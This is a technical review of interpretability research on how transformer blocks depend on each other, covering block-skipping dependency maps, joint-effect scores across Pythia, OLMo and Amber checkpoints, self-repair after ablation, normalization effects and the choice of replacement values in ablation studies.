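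Changes in training moved the score about as much. Muhtar and colleagues raised it from 0.25 to 0.31 with moderate weight decay, and from 0.24 to 0.31 by training on texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 256. So a difference of 0.05 between two published models could come from training settings as easily as from design.

The score is unsuitable for comparing models of different depth. Because of the division, a 32-block model scores 39% lower than a 12-block model with the same average change. Muhtar and colleagues report that the score falls as models get deeper, but the formula alone could produce this decline. The division doesn't affect comparisons between models with the same number of blocks.

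*Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) reports that late blocks tolerate the loss of weakly contributing experts better than early and middle blocks. Routing in late blocks is spread almost evenly across the experts, so they may be more interchangeable. This is consistent with late blocks having weak effects, but the experiment measures harm to the model's output, not changes in later blocks.

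### Looped models and other ways of connecting blocks

A looped model runs the same blocks several times, so it performs more steps with fewer weights. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared 24-step looped models with an ordinary 24-block model and a model grown with LIDAS, which adds copies of the middle blocks. Both the looped models and the grown model had higher depth scores than the ordinary model.

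In the maps of direct effects on later tokens, every fourth block in the grown model and in one of the looped models depended directly on most of the blocks before it. The looped model had four separate blocks at each end and ran another four blocks four times in between. Some repetition is expected in that model, because the same weights return every four steps. The pattern is more informative in the grown model, because its copied blocks could have diverged during training but kept similar roles.

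Using late blocks more didn't guarantee better answers. A model that ran four blocks six times used its late steps more than the ordinary model did, but it scored 33.8% on simple reasoning tasks, compared with the ordinary model's 34.6%, and 3.4% on math word problems, compared with 13.6%. It had a sixth as many separate blocks, which probably explains at least part of the gap on word problems. Repeating the blocks did help on the reasoning tasks, since a model that ran four blocks only once scored 16.6%.

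*Accordion* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a looped mixture-of-experts model to work with different numbers of repeated blocks. Running twelve of its 24 blocks twice raised its average score on 37 tasks by 3.01 percentage points, and running only the first six of those twelve twice gave 89% of that gain. Dropping the other six repetitions therefore lowers the average score by about a third of a point. Because the model was trained with all these arrangements, its tolerance is weak evidence of how well an ordinary model would work with a block missing.

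Other designs change how blocks pass on their results. *DepthBench* (2026) compared 32-block models by scoring how strongly skipping a block affected late ones. With the usual residual stream, only about 1% of these scores exceeded 0.45. The share was 7% with hyper-connections, which keep several streams in parallel, and 16% with attention residuals, where each block receives a learned mixture of earlier outputs. Part of the 16% may reflect the reweighting of earlier outputs rather than stronger dependencies.

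### What recurs and what varies

Late blocks have weak effects on the blocks after them in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and nearly all the protein models, which differ in training data and objectives. The depth-grown models show that the strength of these effects depends on training as well as design, so stacking many blocks doesn't by itself make the late ones unimportant to each other.

The early part of the map varies more. Models that read a protein in both directions have weak dependencies among their early blocks, and ESM3's effects are weakest there. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, two teams disagree about how much the first blocks matter. The regular four-block pattern has appeared only in models that repeat blocks or were grown by copying blocks.

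The residual stream's growth may weaken late blocks, but limiting it doesn't ensure that they build on each other's results. Muhtar and colleagues found that moderate weight decay limited this growth and raised the causal score. Stronger weight decay limited the growth further but lowered the score to 0.20, below its value without weight decay. LN-Scaling, which also aims to limit the growth, lowered the depth score in experiments by Kapl and colleagues.

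## Pythia, OLMo and Amber: effects that need several blocks together

All these maps come from removing one block at a time, which can completely miss a dependency when two earlier blocks supply the same thing. Suppose block 1 writes a 1 into entry a of the stream and block 2 writes a 1 into entry b. Without these blocks, both entries are 0. Block 3 reads the two entries and writes one number. What it writes depends on its rule:

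| Block 3's rule | Both present | Block 1 skipped | Block 2 skipped | Both skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a · b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the max rule, skipping either block alone leaves block 3's contribution unchanged, so a map of relative changes has two zeros. But skipping both removes that contribution entirely, so block 3 depends completely on the two together. An engineer who relied on the zeros and ran all three blocks in parallel would lose block 3's contribution.

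With the product rule, skipping either earlier block removes block 3's entire contribution, so both entries are 1 and the contribution appears to depend entirely on each block. The two entries add up to the effect of skipping both blocks only with the sum rule, where each entry is 0.5.

### Parts that stand in for each other

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls the situation in the max example overdetermination. If each of two causes is enough to produce an effect, removing either one leaves the effect in place, so a test that removes one part at a time misses both.

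A neural network can easily compute such a rule. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. When a and b are each 0 or 1, this equals max(a, b). The paper tested three methods of finding the parts that matter on a small transformer built to compute this formula, and none of them found both inputs. One method, which removes parts one after another, discarded the first input because removing it changed nothing, and then had to keep the second.

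Another test starts with both blocks skipped and restores one. With the max rule, restoring either block brings back the full contribution, so this test finds both, but with the product rule, restoring one block does nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) works through both cases. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine removal and restoration to tell the rules apart. They found that parts joined by an "or" are typically backups for the same function, while parts joined by an "and" often do different jobs that the result needs. A dependency map could use the same combination, but it would take one run per pair of blocks instead of one per block.

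Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, which are units within attention sublayers, help produce that name. The model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate, which is a form of self-repair. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

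Gong and colleagues prove that scoring parts one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant part. Their method removes the three known heads, then checks which other heads have become more important. Given a randomly chosen backup and a randomly chosen other head, it ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removals. One could adapt this to blocks by permanently removing one block and recomputing the whole dependency map.

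### Adding and subtracting runs

Kim and Lim developed a measure for effects that involve several blocks. Let X be the stream that enters block 1, and let F₁₂ be the stream after blocks 1 and 2 have both run. F₁ is the stream if only block 1 runs, and F₂ is the stream if only block 2 runs. With h₁ and h₂ for the blocks' contributions,

F₁₂ = X + h₁(X) + h₂(X + h₁(X))

F₁ = X + h₁(X)

F₂ = X + h₂(X)

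To find what the two blocks do beyond their separate effects, Kim and Lim subtract F₁ and F₂ from F₁₂. This subtracts the original stream twice, so they add X back once:

U₁₂ = F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂ + X = h₂(X + h₁(X)) − h₂(X)

They call U₁₂ the connected component of the two blocks. For neighbouring blocks, it is exactly the difference that a skipping map measures.

For three blocks, they subtract the result of every pair, add back the single-block results and subtract X:

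U₁₂₃ = F₁₂₃ − F₁₂ − F₁₃ − F₂₃ + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ − X

Everything the first two blocks write cancels, which leaves only contributions of block 3 on different inputs:

U₁₂₃ = h₃(F₁₂) − h₃(F₁) − h₃(F₂) + h₃(X)

The four terms are, in order, what block 3 writes with both earlier blocks present, with only block 1, with only block 2 and with neither. The component is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the max rule, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the product and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the sum. Under the sum rule, block 3 depends on both earlier blocks, but their separate effects add up to everything it writes.

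The pattern continues for longer windows of k blocks. The run with all k blocks has a plus sign, runs missing one block have a minus sign, runs missing two have a plus sign, and so on. Game theorists use the same alternating sum to calculate how much a group of players earns beyond what its smaller groups account for.

To compare models and checkpoints, Kim and Lim divide the component's length by the length of what the last block writes when all the earlier blocks in the window are present:

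score = ‖U‖ / ‖hₖ(stream after all the earlier blocks)‖

They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For two neighbouring blocks, the score is the relative change used by Csordás and colleagues. The score isn't a percentage and can exceed 1, because U combines several contributions and the denominator contains only one. If block 3 writes 1 with both earlier blocks present, 2 with either one alone and 0 with neither, the component is 1 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −3 and the score is 3.

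Taking the length discards the sign, so the max rule and the product rule both score 1. Kim and Lim describe the component as computation that appears only when all the blocks act together. That description fits the product rule, but under the max rule block 3 writes the same 1 even when only one earlier block is present, and the −1 only corrects for counting that 1 twice. A high score may therefore mean either that the last block needs all the others or that the others can replace each other.

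The score doesn't measure the number of sequential steps either. Suppose block 1 writes a, block 2 copies a into b, and block 3 copies b into a third entry. Removing block 1 or block 2 leaves block 3 with nothing to copy, so the component is again +1. This is the same score as the product, even though copying needs three sequential steps and the product needs only two, because its blocks 1 and 2 could run in parallel.

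### Growth during training

Kim and Lim applied the measure to seven models with published checkpoints from different stages of training: five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. They used Wikipedia text and windows of two to six adjacent blocks. They calculated the component at every token, averaged it over tokens and took the geometric mean over all windows in each model.

| Model | 2 blocks | 3 blocks | 6 blocks |
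|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 1.38 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 1.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.11 → 0.48 | 0.02 → 0.81 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

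The scores rose during training in every model and for every window length. Before training, blocks already responded to their neighbours, but the effects were close to additive, and each extra block in the window cut the score by roughly half. After training, adding blocks no longer shrank the scores in this way. In Pythia-1.4B, the scores stayed near their starting level until the model had trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. In Pythia-410M, the highest scores ended up in a band of early blocks, though not the very first ones.

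The comparison covers different parts of training in different models. The Pythia measurements start with untrained weights and stop at step 64,000 of 143,000. OLMo's start after 4 billion tokens, and Amber's start at the earliest checkpoint its developers released. Both models' starting scores are still close to those of untrained Pythia models.

It is less clear that the six-block scores reflect organized computation by six blocks. Each is the length of a sum of 32 contributions, compared with four for a three-block score. If the last block's response varies in unrelated ways from one combination to the next, the length of the sum grows with the square root of the number of contributions. For the trained Pythia-6.9B, dividing the scores for three to six blocks by this square root gives 0.27, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.25. So the rise from 0.54 for three blocks to 1.40 for six is about what one would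 expect if the last block responded somewhat irregularly to each combination. Kim and Lim also advise against comparing the growth ratios of different window lengths as if they measured the absolute strength of the effects.

Part of the score's growth over training may come from larger contributions, because the score divides by the last block's contribution but doesn't correct for the size of the earlier ones. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) found that the average contribution in six training runs of Pythia-160M grew from 0.39 to 0.59 of the stream's length between steps 14,000 and 143,000. They also removed scaled versions of the contributions, with the same relative size at both checkpoints. On average, this changed the predictions less at the later checkpoint, although the smallest removals changed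 them more. In these runs, skipping a block became more harmful mainly because the blocks' contributions grew, not because the rest of the model became more sensitive overall.

When contributions are small, a three-block component grows roughly with the product of the sizes of the two earlier contributions, and a six-block component with the product of the sizes of the five earlier ones. If every contribution grew by half, three-block components would grow by a factor of about 2.3 and six-block components by about 7.6. Kim and Lim found factors of 3 to 5 for three blocks and 14 to 64 for six, so larger contributions probably explain only part of the increase, unless the contributions grew much faster early in training.

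Not every model becomes more sensitive to losing a block during training. Tao and colleagues skipped single blocks in five published training runs and counted how often the most likely next token changed. These changes became more common in Pythia 1.4B, SmolLM2, and OLMo-2 1B and 13B. In OLMo-2 7B, the rate fell from 14.6% to 13.1% on general text. The rate measures harm to the prediction, so it could fall even while the blocks become more dependent on each other.

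*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) distinguishes joint from redundant processing, which Kim and Lim's score does not. It reports that interactions in the middle layers are mostly synergistic, meaning the parts together carry information that none carries alone. Early and late layers rely more on redundant information. Untrained networks lack this pattern, which supports the view that models learn joint dependence in training.

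### Deleting the component

A component could be large without mattering for the answer. To test this, Kim and Lim ran the model up to the end of a window, subtracted the component from the stream and let the remaining blocks run as usual. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at every token. These are the factors by which perplexity rose in two of the models:

| Blocks in window | Pythia-6.9B, component | Pythia-6.9B, random | Amber-7B, component | Amber-7B, random |
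|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 809 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 63 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1,472 | 162 | 2.7 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 1,253 | 898 | 1.8 | 1.20 |

Subtracting the component did more harm in all 35 combinations of model and window length, so its direction matters. But the gap varies widely, and in Pythia-410M the factors for five blocks were nearly equal, at 6.4 and 5.9.

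The factors also vary erratically with window length, which suggests that a few fragile windows dominate them. For two blocks, subtracting the component leaves X + h₁(X) + h₂(X), which is the same as running both blocks in parallel. Llama 2 7B's perplexity rose by only about half when thirteen pairs of blocks ran in parallel, but those pairs left out the first few blocks. Pythia-6.9B's factor of 6.6 may therefore come largely from its earliest windows. Its early blocks are fragile, since removing blocks 3 to 6 raises its perplexity from 19.3 to 8,146.

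In longer windows, the deletion can produce a stream that the model would never compute. Under the max rule, the component is −1, so subtracting it raises block 3's output from 1 to 2, above its maximum of 1. The later blocks may then fail because this value is outside the normal range, rather than because they have lost the result of a joint computation.

A random direction is a weak control, because the stream of Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions and a random vector is nearly at right angles to any particular direction the model uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared random vectors with differences between two real streams, and found that real differences of the same length changed GPT-2's predictions more.

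This had already misled researchers studying sparse autoencoders, which approximate a stream as a combination of a few learned directions. The autoencoders' errors had seemed unusually harmful because they disturbed the model far more than random vectors of equal length did. When Lee and Heimersheim compared the errors with more realistic vectors, most of the gap disappeared, though the result varied between layers.

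Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found a possible reason in six newer models. The models largely absorb small disturbances, but a push along a direction that represents a single concept, such as gender, affects them more than a push along a mix of two such directions. Random directions showed no such difference. A component calculated from the model's own contributions probably contains more of the directions that later blocks respond to than a random vector does, so it could disrupt the model more even if it had nothing to do with joint computation.

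The choice of control can reverse a result. Tao and colleagues measured how quickly the change caused by skipping a block fades as it passes through later blocks. At the end of Pythia-160M's training, this change faded slightly more than a random change of the same size, but slightly less than a change made from the same block's contribution at another token.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses stricter controls. It compares vectors added to the stream to change a model's behaviour with three kinds of control vector: those of the same length, those made from the same examples with shuffled labels, and those that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors had a clear effect on the intended behaviour (0.124 on the paper's scale), while the effects of all three controls were near zero.

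As a similar control, Kim and Lim could subtract another token's component, rescaled to the same length. They could also add the original component. If adding it did as much harm as subtracting it, the model would just be sensitive to that direction, and the deletion test would be weak evidence of what the blocks compute together.

### Which blocks can a model lose?

Engineers often look for removable blocks by comparing the residual stream at different depths. A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when the same tokens are arranged similarly in two sets of vectors. If a stretch of blocks hardly changes this arrangement, those blocks seem safe to remove.

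In all seven models, pairs of blocks with more similar streams tended to have lower two-block scores. The rank correlations ranged from −0.19 in Pythia-6.9B to −0.66 in Pythia-1B. (Kim and Lim say that these cover all pairs of blocks, although they describe their measurements as limited to adjacent ones.)

They then removed stretches of two, three or four consecutive blocks and checked how well each measure had ranked the stretches by the damage their removal caused. Outside Amber, there were 18 combinations of model and stretch length. Their own score correlated more strongly with damage in nine of them, and CKA did in the other nine. But engineers mostly care about which stretch a measure recommends removing, and CKA was better at choosing it. In the Pythia models, CKA's choice led to lower perplexity in 12 of 15 cases, although the difference was often small.

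The two-block score doesn't reliably show which pairs are safe to remove. In Pythia-1B, blocks 1 and 2 had the lowest score of any neighbouring pair, but removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1. Removing the highest-scoring pair, blocks 13 and 14, raised it only to 90.6. Block 2 may hardly depend on block 1, but the rest of the model depends on their output. CKA correctly identified blocks 1 and 2 as the riskiest pair to remove.

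In Amber-7B, the two measures disagreed. The correlation between CKA and damage was close to zero or had the wrong sign, while Kim and Lim's score still ranked the damage moderately well, with correlations of 0.57, 0.49 and 0.32. The intact model has a perplexity of 11.0. These are the perplexities after removal:

| Blocks removed | Lowest joint score | Highest CKA | Lowest CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
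| 2 | 23.8 | 55.7 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 32.1 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 40.7 | 49.9 | 34.8 |

The stretches that CKA rated riskiest were safer to remove than those it rated safest. For three and four blocks, they were also safer to remove than the joint score's choices, so the joint score didn't reliably identify the best stretch either.

Blocks 27 and 28 were the two-block stretch selected for removal using CKA, and blocks 27 to 29 were the three-block stretch. Removing block 29 along with the other two lowered the perplexity from 55.7 to 32.1. Block 29 apparently makes the model's predictions worse when the two blocks before it are missing, which could not be detected by calculating the effect of removing each block separately.

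*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) makes the general point that the effect of removing several layers together usually differs from the sum of their separate effects. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in about 53,000 shortened models. They divided four models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families into groups of two layers and tested removing every combination of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model. They applied the same alternating sum as Kim and Lim, but to the increase in loss.

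Each model had a few critical groups, and removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity. Removing two of these raised perplexity by much less than the sum of their separate increases, because a model that has already failed can't get much worse. For the other groups, removing two that were close together raised perplexity by more than the sum, as in the max example. This excess shrank as the groups got further apart and was close to zero beyond about ten layers.

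Su and colleagues found that similar contributions, measured by CKA, partly predicted this extra damage in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, even between groups at the same distance. The relation was weak in Qwen3-14B and absent in Gemma. So some neighbouring blocks may stand in for each other because they do similar work, but this doesn't explain the effect in every model.

Their results also limit what the Amber comparison can show about choosing blocks. When they removed four or more groups, the best choice was always spread over two or three separate stretches. Removing the best single stretch instead gave 18% to 588% higher perplexity. Kim and Lim tested only single stretches, so even a perfect ranking of these could miss much better choices.

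### Distance, cost and unfamiliar inputs

Kim and Lim combine only adjacent blocks, so they can start every combination from a stream that the model computes and bypass nothing outside the window. But if block 30 uses something from both block 5 and block 25, no window of six blocks contains all three. The extra loss that Su and colleagues measured shrinks with distance, which suggests that most such effects are local. However, a distant pair could affect a later block without changing the loss much.

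Longer windows quickly take too much compute, since a window of k blocks has 2ᵏ combinations, which is 64 for six blocks, about a million for twenty and 4.3 billion for all 32 blocks of Amber-7B. Studying a computation that runs through most of the model would require sampling combinations or approximating the sum.

Most combinations also give the last block a stream it never received in training. In a six-block window, the last block's contribution appears in the sum 32 times, and only one of those times is its input from the intact model. Some of the measured dependence may be a reaction to unfamiliar inputs. Replacing each skipped block with its average contribution would reduce this problem. Su and colleagues tried this when measuring effects on loss, and removing neighbouring groups still caused an extra increase. Unfamiliar streams therefore don't seem to be the main cause, at least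 in their models.

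## Does a large change mean that the later block used the earlier one?

A high entry in a dependency map shows that the later block's output changes when the earlier block is removed. This alone doesn't show that the later block uses the earlier one in the ordinary sense, which is to build on something the earlier block computed from the text. The output can also change because the later block compensates for the missing one or stops counteracting it, because normalization rescales what is left, or because the residual stream no longer resembles anything that occurred in training.

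### Repair after a removal

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each require a fact to complete, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each sublayer matters for the model's top answer in two ways. The first measure is the sublayer's direct contribution to that answer's score, which they calculated by applying the final matrix to the sublayer's output. The second is how far the score falls when they replace the sublayer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the later sublayers run on the changed input.

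For most prompts and sublayers, removing a sublayer lowered the answer's score by less than the sublayer's own push, even though removal takes away that push and may also break later sublayers. In one example, removing attention sublayer 18 made attention sublayer 20 push the answer harder. Late feed-forward sublayers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues estimate that in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this kind of compensation, but this model was trained without it.

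The paper describes the two responses with a toy model in which an earlier part writes a number x, a later part writes another number, and the output is their sum. Let x be 5:

| Later part | Writes normally | Writes when x is missing | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In a map of relative changes, the eraser's entry would be 1, and the backup's would be infinite because it normally contributes 0. On a colour scale that stops at 1, like the Stanford maps' scale, both would look like very strong dependencies. But the eraser only cancels x, and the backup adds something only when x is missing. A real block does many other things at the same token, so its entry would be less extreme.

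In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for repair in ordinary text by removing one attention head at a time. If a head raises the correct token's score by 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have restored 0.3. They found such repair in several model families, mostly for heads in later blocks. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. At some tokens, removing a head improved the prediction. They concluded that a single clear mechanism was unlikely to explain the repair.

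Some of the repair came from individual neurons that act as erasers. In the last feed-forward sublayer of Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's push in more than 40% of the cases examined. Which neurons help depends on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful at more than 16% of the tokens.

### Opposition that was already there

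Removing a part shows only how the others behave with it and without it. Those two measurements can't distinguish a later part that switches on only when the earlier signal is badly disrupted from one that always opposes its input in proportion to the input's strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore changed the earlier signal in steps. They had four models, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict.

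They moved these neurons between their value on a true statement and their value on a matching false one. The position λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the other statement's value. A later component's support for the correct verdict then roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the support that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the component's response to the signal. If γ is negative, the component works against the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −1. The component's support is then 0 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is neutral and 2 when it is reversed. The component responds to the signal in the same way in all three cases, even though it looks like an inactive backup that turns on when needed.

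Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three positions also predicted the support at two positions between them, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence, seven of the ten heads that the signal could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

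Ahmad and colleagues see this as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. The evidence is good for the components they tested. But they chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, and their main task has a one-word answer, so the ratio of counterweights to other components may be quite different with a different selection of components or a different task.

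Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided up the repair in the name task exactly. They removed heads that fetch the right name and measured

harm = lost push − release − backup − normalization

Release is the repair from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the name's score and lower it less after the removal. Backup is the net change in what all other heads and feed-forward sublayers add to the score, and the rest of the repair comes from the final normalization. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 points of repair, including 0.32 from release and 0.51 from backup. Some of that backup could also come from components that had been lowering the name's score and now lower it less, because the backup term doesn't separate them from components that had been inactive.

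The amount of repair depends on the model. After a loss of 0.5 points, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 and ended up slightly better than before. Pythia-12B restored only 0.12, leaving a loss of 0.38. Its copy-suppression heads normally subtract only 0.2 points, compared with 1.1 in Pythia-410M, so it can regain less when they subtract less.

Later heads in the larger model may still react substantially. In another test on Pythia-12B, the changes in all the remaining heads except the copy-suppression ones added up to just 0.07 points. But when Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive of these heads at their normal outputs, the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88. They suggest that changes in opposite directions may partly cancel in the sum. A dependency map measures the size of changes, not their net effect on the answer, so repair could produce high entries even in a model that restores little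 of its answer.

Self-repair is therefore real but usually partial, and much of it seems to occur because later blocks stop opposing the removed block's output. It is less clear why models learn to behave this way. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream may serve as a guess at the final answer and that each block may correct whatever errors remain, including those that an earlier block left. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) traces the redundancy to hierarchical structure in the training data.

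### Neighbouring blocks that correct each other

Blocks can also oppose each other when none has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the contributions of all pairs of blocks over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each block's contribution tended to point partly against that of the block just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Blocks further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. It was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, and in OLMo 7B it appeared only during training.

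Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one block's contribution to the next block's input from zero to twice its normal length. The next block's opposition to that contribution grew almost in proportion. Scaling the contribution to zero, which is the same for the next block as skipping the earlier one, made the cosine positive, especially in early blocks, meaning that the next block partly added what was missing.

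This puts a lower limit on some entries of a dependency map. A cosine of −0.2 means that part of the later contribution points against the earlier one, and that this part is a fifth as long as the whole later contribution. If removing the earlier block makes that part disappear, the relative change is at least 0.2, and if the part reverses, the change is larger. Some of the high values along the diagonal of NVIDIA's map of a Llama 3.1 model may therefore arise because later blocks no longer correct the removed block.

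A later block that corrects an earlier one could still be using its output. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a block produces several possible interpretations and the next one uses more of the context to remove the wrong ones. For "202" in "1,808,202", for example, the interpretations might be hundreds, thousands and millions. They didn't test this idea directly, but they found that the next block cancels some directions of the earlier contribution almost completely and strengthens others by about half. That fits selection better than a general damping of everything the earlier block wrote.

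### Rescaling by normalization

Rushing and Nanda noticed apparent repair even for heads in the last block of Pythia-1B, where only the final normalization comes after them. They worked out how normalization could cause this. If S is the factor by which it divides the stream in the intact model and S′ is the factor after the removal, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in the head's push

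Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 because the stream has a slightly smaller norm without the head. Rescaling the original score adds 0.30 and losing the head's contribution subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. Rescaling alone makes it seem that more than half of the head's contribution was restored, although no later part of the model has changed what it does.

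Rushing and Nanda found that, on tokens where a head mattered most, this rescaling made up for roughly 30% of the head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that normalization restored at most 0.21 points, and that it slightly increased the harm once they had removed more than about 140 heads. Ahmad and colleagues could attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization, but they replaced a neuron's value with another instead of removing it, which does not necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm.

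In a dependency map, the same rescaling happens at the input of every later sublayer. It probably has little effect on most entries of the map. If a contribution is at right angles to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long, removing it makes the other normalized coordinates only 0.5% larger. A massive activation can have a much larger effect. If one block supplies 99% of the stream's squared length at some token, skipping that block makes every other normalized coordinate ten times as large. The outputs of later blocks may then change completely at that token, even if those blocks used nothing specific to the text.

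One could measure this part of an entry by rerunning the skip with every normalization factor fixed at its value from the intact run. Rushing and Nanda recommend fixing the factors when removing heads. Fixing them gives the later blocks input vectors of unusual length, so it makes sense to compare the new map with the original rather than replace the original.

### What to put in the missing block's place

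Skipping a block replaces its contribution with zero, which may be a value it never produces on any text. Researchers also use its average contribution, its contribution on another text, or a constant chosen to do the least harm. A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose an earlier block writes a number u, which is 11 on half of all texts and 9 on the other half. Three later blocks read u, and these are their average relative changes when something else takes its place:

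| Later block adds | Zero | Average (10) | Value from a random text | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 if u is above 5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (u − 10)² | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a map made by skipping, all three later blocks seem to depend heavily on the earlier one, but only the block that adds u has an output that varies between texts. The block with the threshold depends only on u being large, much as later blocks may depend on a massive activation. The block that adds (u − 10)² always adds 1, but replacing u with zero or with its average, 10, changes that output because u never takes either value.

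A value from another text is at least one that the block really produces. But it may be inconsistent with the rest of the stream, and the result depends on which text one draws. McGrath and colleagues found this method noisy and averaged over 15 other prompts.

The best constant comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do harm. It deletes what the component had computed about the text, and it may also give later parts misleading information, which they call spoofing. Any constant deletes all of the component's information about the text, so one constant can do more harm than another only through spoofing. They therefore look for the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones:

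a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's prediction for text x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. The search for a*, the constant that gives the lowest average L, starts from the component's average output and adjusts it by gradient descent. Replacing the output with values drawn from other texts can't give a lower average L, because each of those values, used as a constant, would give an average L at least as high as a* does.

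Li and Janson compared the methods on the name task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much harm as zero, 33% as much as the average and 18% as much as a value from another text. So for a typical component, nearly nine tenths of the harm from zeroing came from the zero itself rather than the lost information. Zeroing also changed which components seemed important. A more careful test replaces each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The ranking of components from that test had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from zeroing and 0.91 with the ranking from the best constant.

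These percentages measure harm to the final prediction from removing heads and feed-forward sublayers, so they may not hold for a map of whole blocks. The constant that best preserves the prediction may also be a poor choice for preserving a particular later block. But a map made with well-chosen constants would show much more accurately which later blocks use which earlier ones. The changes in rows like that of block 5 in NVIDIA's model would probably shrink, since a constant can supply a massive activation that is the same on every text.

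Replacing a sublayer's output with its average can disrupt a model more than setting it to zero. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested both on the last feed-forward sublayer of Mistral 7B. Setting the output to zero raised perplexity by 3.05, while replacing it with its average raised it by 4.51.

Zero is not a neutral value either. Suppose a neuron is at 5 on a true statement and at 3 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 puts it 4 below neutral, four times as far as the false statement does. In Ahmad and colleagues' notation, λ is −4, but their straight line holds only for λ between −1 and 1.

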